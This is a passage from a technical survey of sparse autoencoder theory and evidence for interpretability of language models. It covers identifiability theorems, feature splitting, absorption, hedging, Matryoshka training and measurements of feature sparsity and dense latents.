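A counting argument gives an amount of data that is enough. Suppose the active values are random and every possible group of k features occurs on k + 1 inputs. Then, with probability 1, k + 1 inputs lie in a single k-dimensional subspace only if they come from the same group. A rival dictionary of the same size has the same number of possible groups, and each can account for at most k + 1 inputs. The rival can therefore account for all the data only if each of its groups spans the same subspace as one true group. If the rival also meets the independence condition, the intersections of these subspaces give the same directions.

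For a million features, about 1.5 trillion inputs are enough to identify the directions when k = 2, and about 10¹⁴⁹ are enough when k = 30. These amounts aren't necessary, and autoencoders sometimes find the right directions from far less data.

### The theory of atomic features

The classical theorems compare dictionaries with the same size and k, but nobody knows either number for a language model. Peng and colleagues extend the comparison to dictionaries of different sizes. They call the hypothetical true features atomic because the model's representations are built from them.

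The theory assumes unit-length directions and non-negative feature values, with at most k features active at once. It also assumes that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every 2k-sparse v and some fixed γ > 0, which is the lower half of the restricted isometry property (RIP), with γ² = 1 − δ_2k. Finally, for every group of k features, the values that occur must be varied enough that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. When k is at least 2, no finite dataset can satisfy this, because finitely many inputs always fit into finitely many lines. The theorem therefore applies to the full set of possible inputs, not to a finite sample.

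Now suppose that a rival dictionary with m′ elements, at most k′ of them active, also meets the RIP condition and fits every input exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that:

- k′ cannot be smaller than k.
- If m′ = m and k′ = k, the rival is the true dictionary in a different order.
- If m′ is smaller than m, then k′ is at least 2k.

Removing even one element therefore at least doubles the number of elements the dictionary needs on some input. With the earlier directions a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (0, 1) and a_3 = (0.6, 0.8), and one feature active at a time, a dictionary with only a_1 and a_2 still fits every input, but it needs two elements instead of one whenever feature 3 is active. This example shows that the factor of two cannot be increased. The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries, which can contain unnecessary or split elements.

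To prove the third claim, Peng and colleagues link each true direction to the rival elements that build it. Any set of up to 2k true directions is linearly independent, so it must link to at least as many rival elements as it has directions. But the variety assumption means that the same k′ rival elements build every combination of a given k features, so those k features link to at most k′ elements in total. If k′ is below 2k, these two facts imply that every true direction can be paired with a different rival element, so the rival has at least m elements.

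For random directions, a second theorem gives a much stronger limit when many elements are missing. Specifying m unit vectors takes m(d − 1) numbers. A smaller dictionary supplies m′(d − 1) of them, and the coefficients that build each true direction supply at most k′ − 1 more per direction. Therefore

k′ ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(m − m′)/m.

In the running case, a dictionary with 900,000 elements would need at least 411 active elements on some inputs.

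Learned dictionaries are usually too small and fit only approximately, so Peng and colleagues also prove a result for them. Let T be the sum of the frequencies of all features beyond the m′ most common ones. A dictionary with m′ elements then recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times T. This requires the right k and an error within a constant factor of the best possible. For any two features, each must also appear without the other at least a fixed fraction of the time. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers on the order of √m′ features. For 131,072 elements, that is 362 times an unknown constant. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is weak, and their simulations recovered a much larger share of features.

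### Testing the theory

If the theory is right, dictionaries that differ in size or training text should share the most common features. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using top-k autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents.

In the autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger autoencoders. When matching latents had to be active on the same texts, the figures were 60% and 66%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

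Autoencoders trained on different datasets shared 26 to 59% of their directions. Principal components, the directions of greatest variance, shared at most 15%, with a median of 1%. Similarity between the datasets is therefore unlikely to explain all of the agreement between the autoencoders. A third prediction, about general and specific features, concerns feature splitting, which the next section covers.

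These results are evidence against autoencoder features being arbitrary, but they do not establish that the shared directions are atomic. A cosine of 0.7 allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart. Two features that nearly always occur together could also produce the same merged direction in every dictionary. One latent in a 4,096-latent autoencoder responded to the word "transform", the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers, while the largest autoencoder mostly separated the three. Peng and colleagues suggest the internal activations of language models as a natural next test.

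### What autoencoder training can find

Training may not find the true dictionary even when it is unique. Three theoretical analyses reach different conclusions about whether it does: *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025), *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025). Much of the disagreement comes from differences in their assumptions.

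| Analysis | Active features | Directions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A fixed maximum per input, with any two rarely together | Random | A modified training method finds every direction |
| Cui and colleagues | Independent, and almost never two at once | No positive overlaps | The best autoencoder recovers the features |
| Tang and colleagues | Almost never two at once | Any unit vectors | Some solutions have zero error but recover no feature |

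Chen and colleagues first prove a uniqueness theorem that does not depend on the training method. The theorem does not assume a known dictionary size, so it also covers rival dictionaries that split a feature into several elements. Its main restriction is that features must rarely occur together. Among the inputs that contain a given feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be much smaller than 1/√m, where m is the number of features. For a million features, that share must be well below 0.1%, and "December" and "Christmas" would certainly occur together more often than that.

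Chen and colleagues' training method directly controls how often each latent is active instead of using the usual sparsity penalty. It lowers a latent's bias if the latent fires more often than its target frequency and raises the bias if the latent almost never fires. They prove that, in a simplified version with a fixed bias and latents that do not influence each other, every feature has a latent pointing in nearly the same direction after a constant number of steps.

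The proof requires a very wide autoencoder. For m features, of which k are active with equal values, it needs at least about m^(1 + k/2) latents, or 10¹⁵ for a million features and k = 3. In simulations with 256 features, three of them active, in 48 dimensions, 2,048 latents were enough to learn features when co-occurrence was low, although the formula gives about a million. Recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%, close to where the theory predicts.

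Chen and colleagues then trained autoencoders with 66,000 latents on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their method reconstructed activations about as well as a top-k autoencoder at the same sparsity, and better than one with a standard sparsity penalty. The true features of Qwen are unknown, so this experiment does not test the recovery theorem.

### When the optimum is wrong or not unique

Cui and colleagues study autoencoders that use the same directions for reading and reconstruction. Under their assumptions, the true directions are an optimal solution, but the recovered feature values are correct only when inputs with two active features are vanishingly rare. In one of their examples, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, which gives the activation vector (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it reconstructs the vector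 perfectly even though the last two values are wrong.

This failure affects any decoder, not just autoencoders, because the last two feature directions are opposite and no decoder can recover both features when they are active together. Assuming no positive overlaps also limits the theorem to at most 8,192 features in 4,096 dimensions.

Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique when there are as many latents as features and the features are extremely sparse. This is not always true with a plain ReLU and no sparsity penalty, which their setting allows. Suppose four features have directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the autoencoder's four directions are the same ones rotated by 45 degrees. For the input (1, 0), two latents each have value 0.71, and their contributions add up to (1, 0). Every other input works the same way, so the error is zero even though no learned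 direction matches a feature. A top-1 rule, which keeps only the largest latent, would exclude this solution.

As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the training loss to errors in coordinates of the activation vector that mix more features. They report that this makes latents easier to interpret in several experiments. This reweighting cannot restore values that the activation vector has lost, as in the example above. Also, how mixed a coordinate is depends on the choice of axes.

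Tang and colleagues show a similar rotated solution and prove a more general result for autoencoders and related methods. When features almost never occur together, the training loss is approximately a sum of separate errors, one for each feature appearing alone. This sum is zero whenever the autoencoder reproduces every a_i, whatever combination of latents it uses. Many solutions do this when there are more latents than features.

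This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues. In the rotated example, each input uses two latents instead of one, so the solution violates the limit k′ = k. Inputs with only one active feature also lack the overlapping groups of features that reveal directions when k is larger. Reconstruction error alone therefore cannot identify the features, and identification also depends on the limit on active latents and the variety of the data.

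Training can also get stuck at a suboptimal solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a top-1 rule. One latent fires for both features and always reconstructs (½, ½), while the other never fires. Adjusting either the encoder or the decoder alone does not reduce the error, and the inactive latent receives no training signal that would make it fire. Restarting inactive latents can help, and it lowered the final training loss on Llama 3.1 8B.

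Their other remedy, feature anchoring, ties some latents to directions researchers already know. On synthetic data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, it raised a top-k autoencoder's recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6%, counting a feature as recovered only if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.95. About ten features could be active per input, ten times the maximum average the approximation theorem allows, so the experiment doesn't directly test that theorem.

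In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues conclude that the negative results describe failures within particular models and do not show that every trained dictionary fails in these ways. They add that the positive theorem applies to real activations only if its assumptions hold, or if another result covers cases where they don't.

### Crowded dictionaries and common features

Crowding in the space can matter as much as the training method. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the synthetic test mentioned earlier, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active features. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried found almost none of the directions. The fourth, which applied a strict top-k limit to every input, recovered 99.9% of them.

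That success is surprising, because the Donoho–Tanner formula gives a limit of about 14 active features for basis pursuit at these sizes, even with the true directions. Training can therefore find the directions even when the exact feature values on a typical input can't be recovered. Each direction affects many inputs, so training can combine evidence from all of them.

The advantage shrank when some features were much more common than others, as in real text. The top-k autoencoder recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' prediction that common features are the easiest to recover, even though these dictionaries had as many latents as features.

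### High scores with constrained directions

Researchers cannot compare latents with the true features of a real language model. They instead measure whether latents reconstruct activations, make sense to people, reveal known concepts and support targeted edits. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether high scores on these measures require accurate feature directions.

The autoencoders had 73,728 latents and were trained on a layer of Gemma-2-2B. In one version, each latent's reconstruction direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The interpretability score in the table is how accurately a language model predicted which texts would activate a latent, given a description of that latent. The aim of the editing test was to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

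| Measure | Fully trained | Kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The constraint still allows a good deal of learning. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 uniformly random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.1 with any given feature. A latent that starts there can turn by up to 37 degrees, which brings it much closer to the feature but raises the cosine to at most about 0.68. The near-equal scores therefore show that these measures tolerate large errors in direction, not that purely random directions do equally well.

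Completely fixed random directions did worse on most measures. Explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. But at one sparsity level, the random directions detected known concepts as well as the fully trained autoencoder did. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the dictionary's size, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a given concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than of sparse autoencoders, and suggest that new methods should have to clearly beat these baselines.

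### Agreement between training runs

Another indirect test is to train two autoencoders on the same data from different random seeds. If the directions can be identified from the data and training finds them, the two dictionaries should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that they often do not. Chen and colleagues report that, in that work, top-k autoencoders were more sensitive to the seed than those trained with a standard sparsity penalty.

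The share of latents that recur depends on which latents researchers count. In Delisle and Tan's comparison, described earlier, about half of the randomly chosen latents had a close match in a second autoencoder, but few of those with the largest effect on the model's predictions did. Chen and colleagues compared three seeds on Qwen and found their method more consistent than top-k, but the standard penalty was more consistent than both in three of four comparisons. They counted only the latents with the strongest or most selective activity, either 0.3% or 0.05% of the 66,000 (roughly 200 or 33).

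If runs with different seeds disagree, at least one has missed some of the features, but a true dictionary may still exist. Peng and colleagues suggest that dictionaries that are too small reliably recover only the most common features, while the rest of their latents can vary. This would explain the disagreement even if there is a true dictionary. Their evidence comes from embedding models and from comparisons across sizes and datasets, so it qualifies Paulo and Belrose's finding without contradicting it.

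Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a training penalty can lead every run to the same solution when many would fit equally well. The penalty that Delisle and Tan added in GPT-2 made separate runs agree on most of the top latents, but the reconstruction error did not show that those shared directions were the ones the model uses.

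## What do feature splitting and absorption do to the guarantees?

When researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace one general latent, which is called feature splitting. For example, separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks may replace a latent for punctuation. The narrower latents tend to have similar directions because each must still supply the part of the activation vector that all punctuation shares. If the shared part has length 1 and each latent adds its own part of length 1/3, orthogonal to the shared part and to the other added parts, any two latents have a cosine of 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9.

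### Two nearly parallel directions

If unit vectors a_1 and a_2 have cosine c, then δ_2 = c for that pair. Candès's theorem needs δ_2 below 0.414 to cover even one active feature, and its sharpest version needs δ_2 below 0.707. A single pair with c = 0.9 therefore puts the whole dictionary outside both.

The activation vectors for "feature 1 has value 1" and "feature 2 has value 1" are then only 0.45 apart, compared with 1.41 for orthogonal directions.

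As with "cat" and "happy", suitable probes can separate the two features, but here the probes have to be long, and a probe multiplies random noise in the activation vector by its length. For each quantity, the table gives the shortest probe that removes all interference between the two features.

| Quantity | Probe | Length | At c = 0.9 | At c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_1 | (a_1 − c a_2)/(1 − c²) | 1/√(1 − c²) | 2.29 | 1 |
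| z_1 + z_2 | (a_1 + a_2)/(1 + c) | √(2/(1 + c)) | 1.03 | 1.41 |
| z_1 − z_2 | (a_1 − a_2)/(1 − c) | √(2/(1 − c)) | 4.47 | 1.41 |

The sum is easier to read than with orthogonal directions, but the individual values are harder to read. For ten latents with pairwise cosine 0.9, the factors are 1.05 for the sum and 3.0 for each latent. An observer can therefore be quite sure that some punctuation mark is present but unsure which one.

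### Guarantees for groups

Splitting also makes the dictionary larger, but this only slightly increases the number of dimensions needed. In the typical-case formula for linear readouts, d ≥ 2k ln(2m/δ)/ε², the number of directions m appears only inside the logarithm. Doubling it from one million to two million adds only 166 dimensions at k = 30 and ε = 1/2, an increase of 4%. The larger problem is that the nearly parallel directions violate the formula's assumption that directions are random.

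Suppose instead that the million directions form 500,000 pairs and are otherwise random. The two directions in each pair have cosine similarity 0.9, and no two active features belong to the same pair. Interference from other pairs grows with the length of the probe, as noise does. At a 10% failure rate, the formula allows only five active features if the readout must recover each member of a pair separately, but still allows 30 if it must recover only each pair's sum.

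Compressed sensing has a version of the restricted isometry property (RIP) for groups. Let v_g be the total contribution of group g to the activation vector. The group version requires

(1 − δ) Σ‖v_g‖² ≤ ‖Σ v_g‖² ≤ (1 + δ) Σ‖v_g‖²

whenever the number of active groups is within a stated limit. Overlaps inside a group no longer matter, because v_g already includes them. Yonina Eldar and Moshe Mishali proved in 2009 that if this holds for 2k groups with δ < √2 − 1, minimising Σ‖v_g‖ recovers every combination of k active groups. The proof follows the same steps as Candès's, with groups in place of single features.

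The paired dictionary shows how much this can help. The second direction of each pair can be written as a_2 = 0.9 a_1 + 0.436 w, where w is a unit vector orthogonal to a_1. The vectors a_1 and w span the same plane as the original pair, and across all pairs they behave like a million random directions. With a million random directions, basis pursuit can recover every combination of about 107 active features. Each pair uses two directions, so in these coordinates it recovers every combination of about 53 active pairs. The observer can then solve for the two members of each pair exactly if there is no noise, but with noise this last step can multiply the error by up to 1/√(1 − c), or about 3.2.

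The group theorem requires the observer to know which directions belong together, but a 2011 result by Candès, Eldar, Deanna Needell and Paul Randall does not. In their setting, a signal f = Dz is built from a dictionary D that may contain nearly parallel or even identical directions, and the observer has fewer random measurements than f has dimensions. If D is a tight frame and most of the inner products between f and the dictionary's directions are small, the observer can recover f accurately however coherent D is. The theorem bounds the error in f but not in z, so it can guarantee a good reconstruction without identifying the latents that produced it.

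### How the sparsity penalty causes absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent remains but stops firing on inputs where a more specific latent has taken over its role. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) introduced the term and showed how the usual training objective produces it.

Suppose feature 2 implies feature 1, as "the word is *short*" implies "the word starts with S". The two have orthogonal unit directions a_1 and a_2, and each has value 1 when active. Feature 1 occurs alone with probability p_10 and together with feature 2 with probability p_11. Consider an autoencoder with two latents and a parameter t between 0 and 1:

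| Latent | Reads along | Writes along | Value on a_1 | Value on a_1 + a_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | a_1 − t a_2 | a_1 | 1 | 1 − t |
| Specific | a_2 | a_2 + t a_1 | 0 | 1 |

When both features are active, the reconstruction is (1 − t)a_1 + (a_2 + t a_1) = a_1 + a_2, which is exact for every t. The average sum of latent values, which the sparsity penalty is meant to reduce, is

p_10 + (2 − t)p_11.

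It falls steadily as t rises from 0, where each latent matches one feature, to 1, where the general latent is inactive whenever feature 2 is present. A single active latent then represents what two latents represented at t = 0.

Shi and colleagues point out that this derivation compares autoencoders from only one family and lets the specific latent's writing direction grow longer than 1. It therefore does not show that the best autoencoder absorbs. A short argument shows this for the example if writing directions must have unit length. By the triangle inequality, the latent values in any exact reconstruction of x then add up to at least ‖x‖. For a_1 + a_2 this minimum is √2, which a single latent along (a_1 + a_2)/√2 reaches, while two separate latents need a total of 2. So no exact autoencoder with unit-length directions has a lower penalty than full absorption.

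The features in this example are orthogonal, so absorption does not require superposition. The true directions have δ_2 = 0, and a linear probe along a_1 reads the general feature perfectly. But the learned directions a_1 and (a_1 + a_2)/√2 have a cosine of 0.707, the value at which the sharpest RIP theorem stops covering one active feature. A learned dictionary may therefore fail the RIP condition because of its training objective, even when the model's own directions satisfy it.

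### The recall lost

The general latent now fires only when feature 1 occurs without feature 2. The share of feature 1's occurrences that it misses is

p_11/(p_10 + p_11),

which is the probability of the specific feature given the general one. In the synthetic test of Chanin and colleagues, the general feature was active on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, so full absorption loses 20% of the recall. If several specific features that never occur together are all absorbed, their shares add up. Precision stays at 100%, so a researcher who looks only at inputs that activate the latent will see nothing wrong.

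The general feature's latent never activates on the absorbed case. An observer can restore recall by treating the general feature as present when either its own latent or an absorbing latent is active, but must first find every latent that has absorbed part of it.

Absorption can also be partial. In the synthetic test, when the general feature's value varied, its latent fired at only 0.22 on inputs where both features had value 1, and did not fire when the general feature's value was 0.75. When the specific feature occasionally appeared without the general one, the general feature's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both.

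Chanin and colleagues used spelling for their test on language models, since the right answer is known. One autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B had a latent that appeared to detect words starting with S. It did not fire on "short", but a latent for that specific word did. The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the latent's component along the probe's direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

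Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. They consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent dominates. Shi and colleagues note that the measure also depends on hand-chosen thresholds, has no estimated false-positive rate and covers only first-letter spelling. There is much stronger evidence that absorption occurs than for how often it affects other kinds of feature.

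### Too few latents

Using a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption leads to a different error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. When a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, the latent for that feature mixes in part of the other.

Take a general feature active on 25% of inputs and a specific one active on 5%, always together with the general feature, and allow only one latent. If the latent points along a_1, it reconstructs the general feature perfectly and misses the specific one, for an average squared error of 0.05. The best single direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix of average products,

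| | a_1 | a_2 |
|---|---|---|
| a_1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| a_2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

which is proportional to a_1 + 0.24 a_2. Its error is 0.038. In the corresponding experiment, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the specific direction as of the general one.

Reconstruction error causes hedging, so a stronger sparsity penalty does not remove it in this example. A strong penalty did remove hedging when two features were correlated but either could occur alone. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent picked up a negative amount of the second feature, regardless of the penalty's strength.

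Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continuing training, and checking how far the old directions moved along the new ones compared with a control. Hedging fell sharply as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. In one case they added a single latent, and it came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such files.

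A mixed latent can be correct. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks merged correlated features when dimensions were scarce. Shi and colleagues observe that a dictionary that reproduces such a merger describes the network correctly, even though it doesn't match the list of features in the data.

### Latents made of other latents

A sparsity penalty can also favour combining features that are independent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active at a time.

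The nine-latent dictionary has much worse geometry. If the six original directions are orthogonal, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine of 1/2, which already breaks Candès's condition for one active latent. With two active latents, even uniqueness fails, because

"blue square" + "red circle" = "blue circle" + "red square".

The six-latent dictionary describes the same vector in only one way, as blue, red, square and circle. This description leaves out which colour goes with which shape, information that the vector also lacks.

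Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions learned by the first. It had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts related to science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

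They also tested whether smaller dictionaries were complete. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in an autoencoder half its size. Adding such latents to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its reconstructions, so it had missed some information as well as describing some more coarsely.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further. They conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to produce such a set, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They remain uncertain whether canonical units exist.

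The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the lat directions, and the experiment did not test whether the model uses the components it found. Absorption would also produce some of these decompositions. If the Einstein latent has absorbed "starts with E", its direction will contain that component even if the model has a separate feature for Einstein.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to prevent absorption. Their autoencoder orders its latents and is trained to reconstruct each activation several times, using successively larger groups of latents, each starting from the first latent. For Gemma-2-2B, the groups contained 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536 latents.

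In the two-feature example, suppose the initial group contains only the general latent. When both features are active, the group's squared error is 1 if that latent fires normally and 2 if it does not fire. Absorption now increases the reconstruction error, whereas before it did not.

With an average of 40 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues compared the result with a standard autoencoder of the BatchTopK type, which fixes the average number of active latents:

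| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka latents also had lower cosine similarity to their nearest neighbours, and removing one concept disturbed others less. Training took about 50% longer and reconstruction was slightly worse, but the language model's prediction error was about the same for both types when more latents were active.

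A less visible drawback is hedging, which occurs because the initial groups are small dictionaries. In the example, the first group is the one-latent autoencoder of the previous calculation, so its best direction again tilts towards the specific feature. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of the specific feature's direction to the general latent's encoder direction, while absorption subtracts some. In a synthetic test, they made the two errors nearly cancel by giving smaller groups less weight in the training objective. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both the standard and the Matryoshka versions, though one score was better with higher weights. However, a single set of weights cannot balance the errors for every feature.

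Matryoshka training also leaves some identification problems unsolved. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. Since the method imposes a hierarchy, finding general and specific latents is weak evidence that the model itself has a hierarchy.

### Artefact or real hierarchy?

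Splitting may be an artefact of training, or it may reveal finer features that the model has, and both can happen in the same dictionary. For example, a model could have features for "punctuation" and "comma" but none for "punctuation except commas".

Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and others that shows splitting without any hierarchy. The data came from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. But a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two, across a wide range of sparsity penalties. An autoencoder can therefore split a feature just because splitting lowers the loss.

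Peng and colleagues give the main argument for a real hierarchy. They prove that a sufficiently large dictionary with the right sparsity can identify when a general feature and its specific versions are active, provided that this family of features is common enough. Their result is compatible with the derivation of absorption because the two make different assumptions about feature values. In the absorption example, both features always have value 1 when active together, so the specific latent can supply exactly the right amount of the general direction. If the values vary separately, the specific latent still supplies the two directions in a fixed ratio, which is usually wrong. The general latent must then fire to correct the difference, so absorption no longer reduces the number of active latents.

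Absorption may be especially likely for spelling features, because a given word always starts with the same letter. It may be less likely for features whose strength varies between texts.

The theory predicts that general latents lost to splitting will return in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues looked for this in a text-embedding model, using words that begin with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of words that activated the best general "a" latent.

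| Latents in autoencoder | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words in place of the general latent. The largest autoencoder had both specific latents and a general one that worked again. The nearly parallel directions also disappeared. Among the latents selected for "a" prefixes, the median cosine fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072, which is below the typical overlap of about 0.018 between random directions in that model's 3,072 dimensions.

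The larger autoencoders in this comparison also had more active latents, up to 128 instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller autoencoders as many, the dip in the table disappeared. The splitting in this case therefore seems to have been caused more by too strict a limit on active latents than by dictionary size. This fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption is more common in sparser autoencoders. It might also explain the composed latents in GPT-2, but nobody has yet shown that those latents separate into stable parts when the limit is looser.

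Even a general latent that reappears at every larger dictionary size may not be a unit the model uses. Testing whether the model uses a latent requires intervening on its activations. For a split latent, a researcher could remove the component it shares with its neighbours and then change only what remains. If changing the remainder of a "comma" latent affects how the model handles commas but not other punctuation, the model probably has a separate feature for commas. If the change has no effect, the split is more likely an artefact.

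The "short" experiment came close to this test. The latent's effect on spelling disappeared when the shared "starts with S" component was removed, which suggests that the model was still using the general feature on a word where the general latent did not activate. The experiment did not test whether the rest of the latent had a role of its own. Makelov and others also found that a single property in GPT-2, the position of a name in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that those latents do different things.

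## Do trained language models meet the assumptions?

Splitting and absorption are faults of a learned dictionary. Even with a perfect dictionary, the guarantees would depend on how many of the model's features are active at once, how much their directions overlap, whether they occur independently, and whether each has a single direction. Researchers have measured all of these in trained language models, but mostly in small or older ones.

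### How many features are active at once?

In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made an early attempt to count active features. They fitted a dictionary to a model's activations with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. Counting the nonzero coefficients overestimated the number of active features on synthetic data, so they divided the average sum of the coefficients by the average largest one. If 20 features are active, each with value 1, the result is 20. Their preferred version also adds a penalty for reconstruction error.

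They first applied it to token embeddings (a model's input vectors for words and word fragments) from the BERT, TinyStories, GPT-Neo and GPT-2 families. The result was much lower than for Gaussian noise. Across the layers of four BERT models, activations were generally sparsest at the embedding layer, less sparse in the middle and sparser again near the end.

These results do not show whether linear readouts work. On synthetic data, the measure matched the true number of active features only up to about 20 and then levelled off, so it can hardly distinguish 30 active features from 300. It also gives little weight to weakly active features. For example, it counts one feature at value 10 and 30 features at value 1 as four active features in total. Deng and colleagues warn that accuracy may suffer when features far outnumber dimensions, because sparse sums then look nearly Gaussian. Gaussian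 noise is also an easy baseline to beat, because activations that vary mostly along a few directions need few coefficients, whether or not sparse features produced them.

Developers choose the number of active latents in recent autoencoders. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of autoencoders for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, includes one for Qwen3.5-2B-Base that has 32,768 latents and keeps the 50 largest on each token. The model itself has 2,048 dimensions. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models with a penalty proportional to (k − k₀)², where k is the number of active latents and k₀ is a target between 10 and 150. In the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google recommends a target of 30 to 60 for most tasks. The target had little effect on how interpretable the latents were, so interpretability scores do not determine the right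 number of active latents.

Suppose the Qwen model really has 50 active features per token, with values up to 1. The trace argument used earlier then rules out a uniform guarantee, because with 32,768 features in 2,048 dimensions, no choice of directions and probes keeps every linear reading within 1/2 of the true value once more than 23 features can be active. If the directions were random, the typical interference would be √(50/2048), or about 0.16, and a threshold of 1/2 would give about 22 false alarms per token alongside the 50 correct detections. Basis pursuit would still work on most noiseless inputs, since the Donoho–Tanner formula gives a limit of about 370 active features.

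### Signals that are nearly always on

Some latents are active on a large share of tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the same two latents were active most often in every autoencoder examined for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger later in the text, while the other was active on about 35% and was stronger near the start. The densest latents often included pairs with nearly opposite directions, which looked like a failure of training.

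Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether autoencoder training causes dense latents, which they defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents' directions from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on the result. It learned very few dense latents, but when they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of sparser latents, dense latents appeared as before. The density therefore comes from the activations. Most latents active on over 30% of tokens belonged to a pair with nearly opposite directions, which lets two non-negative latents represent one quantity that can be positive or negative.

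Several of these signals are useful at every token because they track the position within a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Removing another signal made the model's predictions less spread out, and the effect shrank when Sun and colleagues froze the normalisation step through which the signal seems to work.

Sparsity therefore fails for some signals but may hold for the rest. If the dense signals span q dimensions, an observer can remove those dimensions and treat what remains as a layer with d − q dimensions. With q = 100 in the running case, a typical random direction would lose 2.4% of its squared length. This works only if the observer knows the dense directions and there are few of them.

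### How much do the directions overlap?

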